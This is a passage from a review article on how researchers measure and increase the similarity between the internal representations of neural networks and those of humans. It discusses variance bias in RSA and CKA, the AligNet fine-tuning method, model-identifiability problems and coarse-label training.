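RSA was unremarkable in ReSi and the best of four measures in this study, but these results conflict less than they seem to because the two studies use different standards to judge the measures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard rests on a human intuition that models of one family belong together. If a transformer and a convolutional network have learned the same information but arranged it differently, a high regression score is correct, yet it counts as a failure in this test. ReSi has a similar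 weakness, because two models that behave identically can still work differently inside.

### Variance is not importance

Most measures treat a signal's variance as a sign of its importance, but a system may rely heavily on a signal that barely changes its activity. The A-only system points to this problem, which no estimator or benchmark removes.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in trained networks, using experiments first published in 2024. A small network learned to report two features of strings of ones and zeros. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required combining them in a highly nonlinear way. The network learned both perfectly, including on strings it had never seen. Yet in its last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard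 one for only about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one.

Easy features take up more of a network's representation than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn them first and features learned early take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The remaining difference arises partly because a nonlinear feature can be represented in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on using different internal boundaries, and no linear transformation turns one of these solutions into another. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and also toward features that are common in the training data.

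When compared using RSA, a network that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. A researcher who relied on RSA would have concluded that networks that computed different functions were more alike than networks that computed the same function.

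The bias also makes the noise ceiling less reliable. Researchers often estimate this ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's, and treat whatever they can't predict as noise. But if two people compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, that feature also counts as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing the feature. For example, the easy-task networks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched each other, but still couldn't do the hard tasks.

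Nobody has shown that human brains have the same bias, but Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that suggests they might. In a 2025 study of language comprehension by Tuckute and colleagues, people shared a few dimensions of brain activity, but these left most of the explainable variance within each person unaccounted for. At present, a more obvious problem is that models usually miss some of what people do share. According to Bosch and colleagues, models' alignment scores rarely reach the noise ceiling.

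A model can predict neural responses well while processing its input differently from the brain. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading network that predicts how mouse neurons respond to video. Its early layers contained a large group of units that responded strongly to everything, a type that does not exist in the retina. Its final stages predicted accurately by combining many specialized response patterns rather than through a biologically plausible mechanism. The team calls the network only a "partial digital twin" of the mouse.

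A high score supports the claim that two systems have some strong signals in common, but not that they share everything important. The easy feature did help control the network's behavior, and the network that had learned both features looked like the networks that had learned only the easy one because it shared a computation with them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore don't conclude that comparing representations is useless. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the features that are easiest to detect and overlooks the rest.

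Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, are more optimistic and argue that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough. They prove that if a linear transformation relates two networks at two neighboring layers, then the individual units that the task requires must also match. The proof uses a common type of artificial neuron whose response stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises, which puts a kink in the response. A linear transformation that preserves information can't remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must line up, and so must the units. The proportion of matched units is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that the task requires.

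This guarantee is strong only for networks with few units beyond those the task needs. If a task needs two units and the layer has 100, as in the A-heavy system, the theorem guarantees a match for only 2% of the layer. For neurons whose activation function has a kink, it also allows matched units to differ in scale, and CKA and RSA penalize such differences. Yamins and Nayebi may be right about compact networks that solve very hard problems, but researchers would need to show that their networks, and the brains they study, come close to that condition.

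### Choosing and combining measures

Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. CKA and RSA both give misleading scores above 0.999 for the A-heavy and A-only systems, so one score does not confirm the other. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases even with measures that depend less obviously on variance. Giving every direction of activity equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because most directions in a large network are noise. In their example network, all but two dimensions of the last layer before the output must be irrelevant to the network's behavior.

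Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages under consistent names, including at least 12 variations of CKA. Two teams that report CKA can use this shared library to make sure they have calculated the same thing, but they still have to work out whether CKA suits their question. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers often choose a measure without much justification, and they call for common best practices, as Soni and colleagues (2024) did for neuroscience.

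The most useful remedy is probably to choose a measure that fits the intended conclusion. Regression in both directions, tested on new stimuli, suits a claim that two systems hold the same information. CKA, RSA or Procrustes suits a claim that they arrange stimuli in the same way, and soft matching suits a claim about individual units. If a particular signal matters, such as size in the four pictures, the most direct test is to try to decode it from each system. A classifier would do no better than chance on the A-only system, because that system contains no information about size.

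A researcher can only read out a signal they know to look for, and reading it out doesn't show that the system uses it. Altering the representation and watching what changes gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to alter with the same variance-based tools, so they can miss the same features. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend first describing what a system can do as completely as possible, then looking for the representations behind each ability. In their small network, this would have revealed the hard feature immediately, because the network gave answers that its largest signals couldn't explain.

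## Do similar representations bring similar behavior, and how can alignment be increased?

Sucholutsky and colleagues answer the first question with a qualified no. Two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list through different steps. Bubblesort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, then repeats this within each side. If both were stopped halfway, their items would usually be in different orders.

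*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) separates the two kinds of similarity mathematically in deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. The basic reason that they can come apart takes one line of algebra. If $W_1$ turns an input $x$ into a hidden representation and $W_2$ turns that into an output, then for any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x.$$

$G$ can stretch and mix the hidden representation, and the new output weights undo the change exactly.

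For example, with the elephant, mouse, truck and teacup, signal A again separates animals from objects and signal B separates large things from small ones. Suppose one network has the hidden units $(10A, B)$ and another has $(A, 10B)$. Both can output A perfectly, so they always agree on which pictures show animals, but the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.02. Now suppose two networks have the same hidden units, $(10A, B)$, but one outputs A and the other outputs B. Their CKA is 1, but their answers match only for the elephant and the teacup, which is no better than chance.

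Still, representations and outputs constrain each other. A network that has lost all information about size can't output size, whatever its output weights, and training a network to output size forces its hidden layer to carry that information. Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore recommend representational alignment as one tool for aligning outputs, alongside more direct methods. Representational alignment may also help find the cause of a bad output, because if two systems read out their representations in the same way, any difference in behavior must come from the representations.

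Researchers can also change a representation directly. "Getting aligned on representational alignment" cites Zou and colleagues (2023), who looked for directions in a model's activity related to honesty and shifted the activity along them to make the model more honest. This kind of steering, a main topic of the 2026 Re-Align workshop, shows that representations can affect behavior people value, but not that the representations have to resemble a person's.

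### A U-shaped link with learning

Early evidence that human-like representations are useful came from Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. Their theory imagines a teacher, Alice, who can see a new object, and a student, Bob, who can't. Alice tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the truck?" If Bob arranges the world differently, some of her answers are wrong in his space. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction that are wrong. Each answer then carries at most

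$$C=1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the number of answers Bob needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. With 10% of the answers wrong he needs about 1.9 times as many as a perfectly aligned student, and with 30% wrong about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the answers tell him nothing. Beyond that point things improve again, because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are wrong can reverse them all and do as well as at 10%. Learning from few examples should therefore be best at high and low alignment and worst in between.

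Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They gave the models between 1 and 80 labeled examples of each class in a standard set of small photographs. Models with high or low alignment learned better than those in the middle, even after correcting for accuracy on ImageNet. Highly aligned models also performed better on sketches, paintings and photographs that tend to fool networks.

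The benefit of high alignment is easier to accept than the explanation for why low alignment also helps. Bob benefits from reversing Alice's answers only if they are wrong more than half the time. For this to happen, a vision model would have to disagree with people systematically, for example by usually placing a dog closer to a truck than to a cat. A model that organizes images in its own way should agree with people about 50% of the time, where the theory predicts the worst learning. Models with low alignment may instead do well because they have useful features that people don't rely on. This would fit Sucholutsky and Griffiths' conclusion that human alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

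Comparing existing models also doesn't show whether alignment causes better learning, since the models differ in many other ways. A stronger test is to make one model more human-like and see what changes.

### Changing a model

Two common ways to increase alignment take much less compute than training a new model. One is to keep the model frozen and learn a transformation of its representations. The other is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training and changes its weights. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix existing features, but it can't add a distinction that the representations lack. Fine-tuning can add one, though it may also distort features that were useful before.

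Both need a target, and human odd-one-out choices often supply it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, set out the objective for a transformation. If $X$ holds a model's responses to the images and $W$ is the transformation, the similarities between images are

$$S=(XW)(XW)^\top.$$

For images $a$, $b$ and $c$, the probability that the model picks $a$ as the odd one out is

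$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how decisive the model is. Suppose the similarity between the dog and the horse is 2, the eggplant's similarity to each is 0, and $T=1$. The model then picks the eggplant with a probability of 79%. Training adjusts $W$ to give people's actual choices a higher probability, with a penalty that discourages drastic changes to the original representation.

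### AligNet

Fine-tuning needs a lot of data, and human judgments are expensive. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with AligNet, a method that uses a modest amount of human data to generate a much larger artificial dataset.

1. They fitted a transformation on top of a large vision model to make it imitate human choices and human uncertainty. The choices came from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects. This teacher model predicted 61.7% of people's choices in a test, against a noise ceiling of 66.7% and a chance level of 33.3%.
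2. They ran the teacher on ImageNet and grouped the images into clusters by its representations. They used the clusters to draw triplets, usually with two related images and one less related. For each triplet, the teacher supplied a probability for every possible choice, so a hard triplet got a label that reflected the uncertainty.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. This step is called distillation.

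To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human judgments of triplets at three levels. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some contained three from the same category, and some tested the boundary between categories.

| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
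| Same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions. In one of the original models, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that shared their colors, textures or backgrounds. After fine-tuning, they lay close to other animals. The students' scores on broad distinctions exceeded the agreement between people, which is possible because the test counts the majority's choice as correct and individuals often depart from it. The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad distinctions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

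The students also improved at other tasks. With one labeled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This supports the high-alignment side of the U-shaped curve, and the evidence comes from an intervention rather than a comparison of different models. Human-likeness may not explain all of the improvement, because a student can also gain from imitating a larger network. The cleanest control would be a student that learns from the same large network without the human adjustment.

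*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AligNet models with the models they started from. Average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 0.480 to 0.579, but this test used the THINGS judgments, the same source that had shaped the teacher, so it is not independent. The comparison with brains is more informative because AligNet uses no brain data. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques rose from 0.352 to 0.404. This gain is modest, and the correlation remains well below the two animals' noise ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83.

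Mahner and colleagues also broke each model's similarity table into 50 dimensions, such as one for food or one for round objects, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared across 162 other vision models. AligNet raised this consistency in eight of the nine models. Imitating a common teacher doesn't directly explain why the students came to share more dimensions with models that never had that teacher, though it would be enough to make the students resemble one another. Dimensions that many models share seem to be closer to human judgment in general. When the team split each model's dimensions in half, the more widely shared half predicted 42% of people's choices and the other half predicted 37%.

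### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Fitting a model to human choices can make it more useful but also make it harder to learn about people from it. With a full transformation, several very different networks in Avitan and Golan's study came close to the noise ceiling on THINGS, and none was significantly better than all the others. A scientist could not use these results to determine which network works most like human vision.

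Avitan and Golan therefore tested whether the method could identify the model that had generated a set of choices when they already knew which model it was. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices and adjusted each model's temperature until its answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one model in place of the human participants to generate artificial choices. They fitted all 20 models, including the one that had generated the data, from scratch to these choices and tested them on new images. If the method works, the model that generated the data should predict the artificial choices best. They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes.

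With a few thousand triplets, the model that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, a typical size for a small experiment, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The mistakes were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, often ranked first when another model had generated the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

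Much of the problem came from how much the transformation had to change each model. Models that started far from human judgments changed the most, and when one of them generated the data, a different model often predicted its choices better than the generating model did. Restricting the transformation made the right model easier to identify but made all the models worse at predicting real human choices.

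The problem is even harder with real people, because the true "model", the human mind, is not among the candidates. Avitan and Golan studied only odd-one-out choices, so their percentages may not carry over to brain recordings. They recommend testing on images outside the training distribution, or on images chosen to make the models disagree, as the studies of face perception did.

This makes a high score after fitting weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Avitan and Golan tested only transformations, but the same problem probably applies to fine-tuning, because AligNet's students also became more alike. AligNet is still useful as engineering, since it helps models classify photographs better whether or not they work like people.

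### Human-like representations without human judgments

If conventional models mainly lack broad distinctions, training them on coarser categories may be a simpler remedy than imitating people. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet images into between 2 and 64 classes instead of the usual 1,000. To make the classes, they took an existing network's representations, found the direction in which the images varied most and split the images at the median along it. Splitting along a second direction gave four classes, a third gave eight, and so on.

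Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in their similarity to high-level visual areas in people and macaques. They also matched human similarity judgments better than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far larger datasets. Networks trained on coarse labels for just 10,000 images, about 1% of ImageNet, beat the 1,000-class network trained on all of it.

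The labels might have carried over knowledge from the network that produced them. To address this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The resulting network matched the 1,000-class one on human brain activity and beat it on similarity judgments, although it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's labels. Coarse classes based on raw pixels gave worse alignment with the brain than no training at all, so coarseness alone was not enough.

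These results are hard to reconcile with the view that networks become brain-like because they solve difficult tasks. The measure may account for part of the advantage, though. Mehta and Bonner used RSA, which favors high-variance signals, and training on eight broad classes pushes the representations of those classes apart. Their brain results also held with regression, so RSA can't explain the whole advantage. But people can also tell a spaniel from a terrier, and Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that training on a few broad classes can't teach this.

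For language models, the evidence is less direct. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They collected 35,000 answers per model about 128 objects, used them to map the objects by similarity, and compared each model's map with one made from human judgments.

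Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Wider internal layers and a longer maximum input also predicted better alignment. Larger models scored higher on average, but size had no significant effect once the team accounted for other factors. Training on images as well as text didn't help, and it was associated with lower alignment when the other factors were held constant, though the sample contained few such models. GPT-5.4, which the team added for comparison, scored below some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks.

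Instruction tuning may have improved the measurement of the models' representations rather than the representations themselves. Studdiford and colleagues inferred each model's representations from its answers, and a model that follows instructions well will answer their questions more reliably. Comparing the models' internal activity before and after tuning would help to settle this, but they avoided internal activity because there is no agreed way to choose comparable parts of different models. They also stress that their evidence is correlational.

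### The risks of success

If instruction tuning does make representations more human-like, developers may already be unintentionally increasing the first risk that Sucholutsky and colleagues name, which is that AI output becomes harder to tell from human work. But agreeing with people about concepts such as lions and banjos is very different from writing like a person, and the warning would be stronger with evidence that the first leads to the second.

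Their other concern is whose representations a model should copy. In the THINGS experiments, a person's choice matched the majority's only about two-thirds of the time. A teacher fitted to everyone's choices learns something like an average, which AligNet then applies to ImageNet without collecting more human judgments. Some of the disagreement is noise, but some may reflect real differences between groups. Jacoby and McDermott (2017), which Sucholutsky and colleagues cite, found that people in the United States and the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia, differ in the rhythms they tend to expect. A music model aligned with one group would be misaligned with the other. Since transformations take little compute to learn, developers could fit a separate one for each group and check how much the results differ before they settle on a single target.

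Another risk is that aligned models become too similar to one another. AligNet's student models became more alike as they became more like people. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that developers who combine several models usually want them to differ, so that one can correct another's mistakes. Models that all learn from the same teacher may also share its errors, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that they are right.
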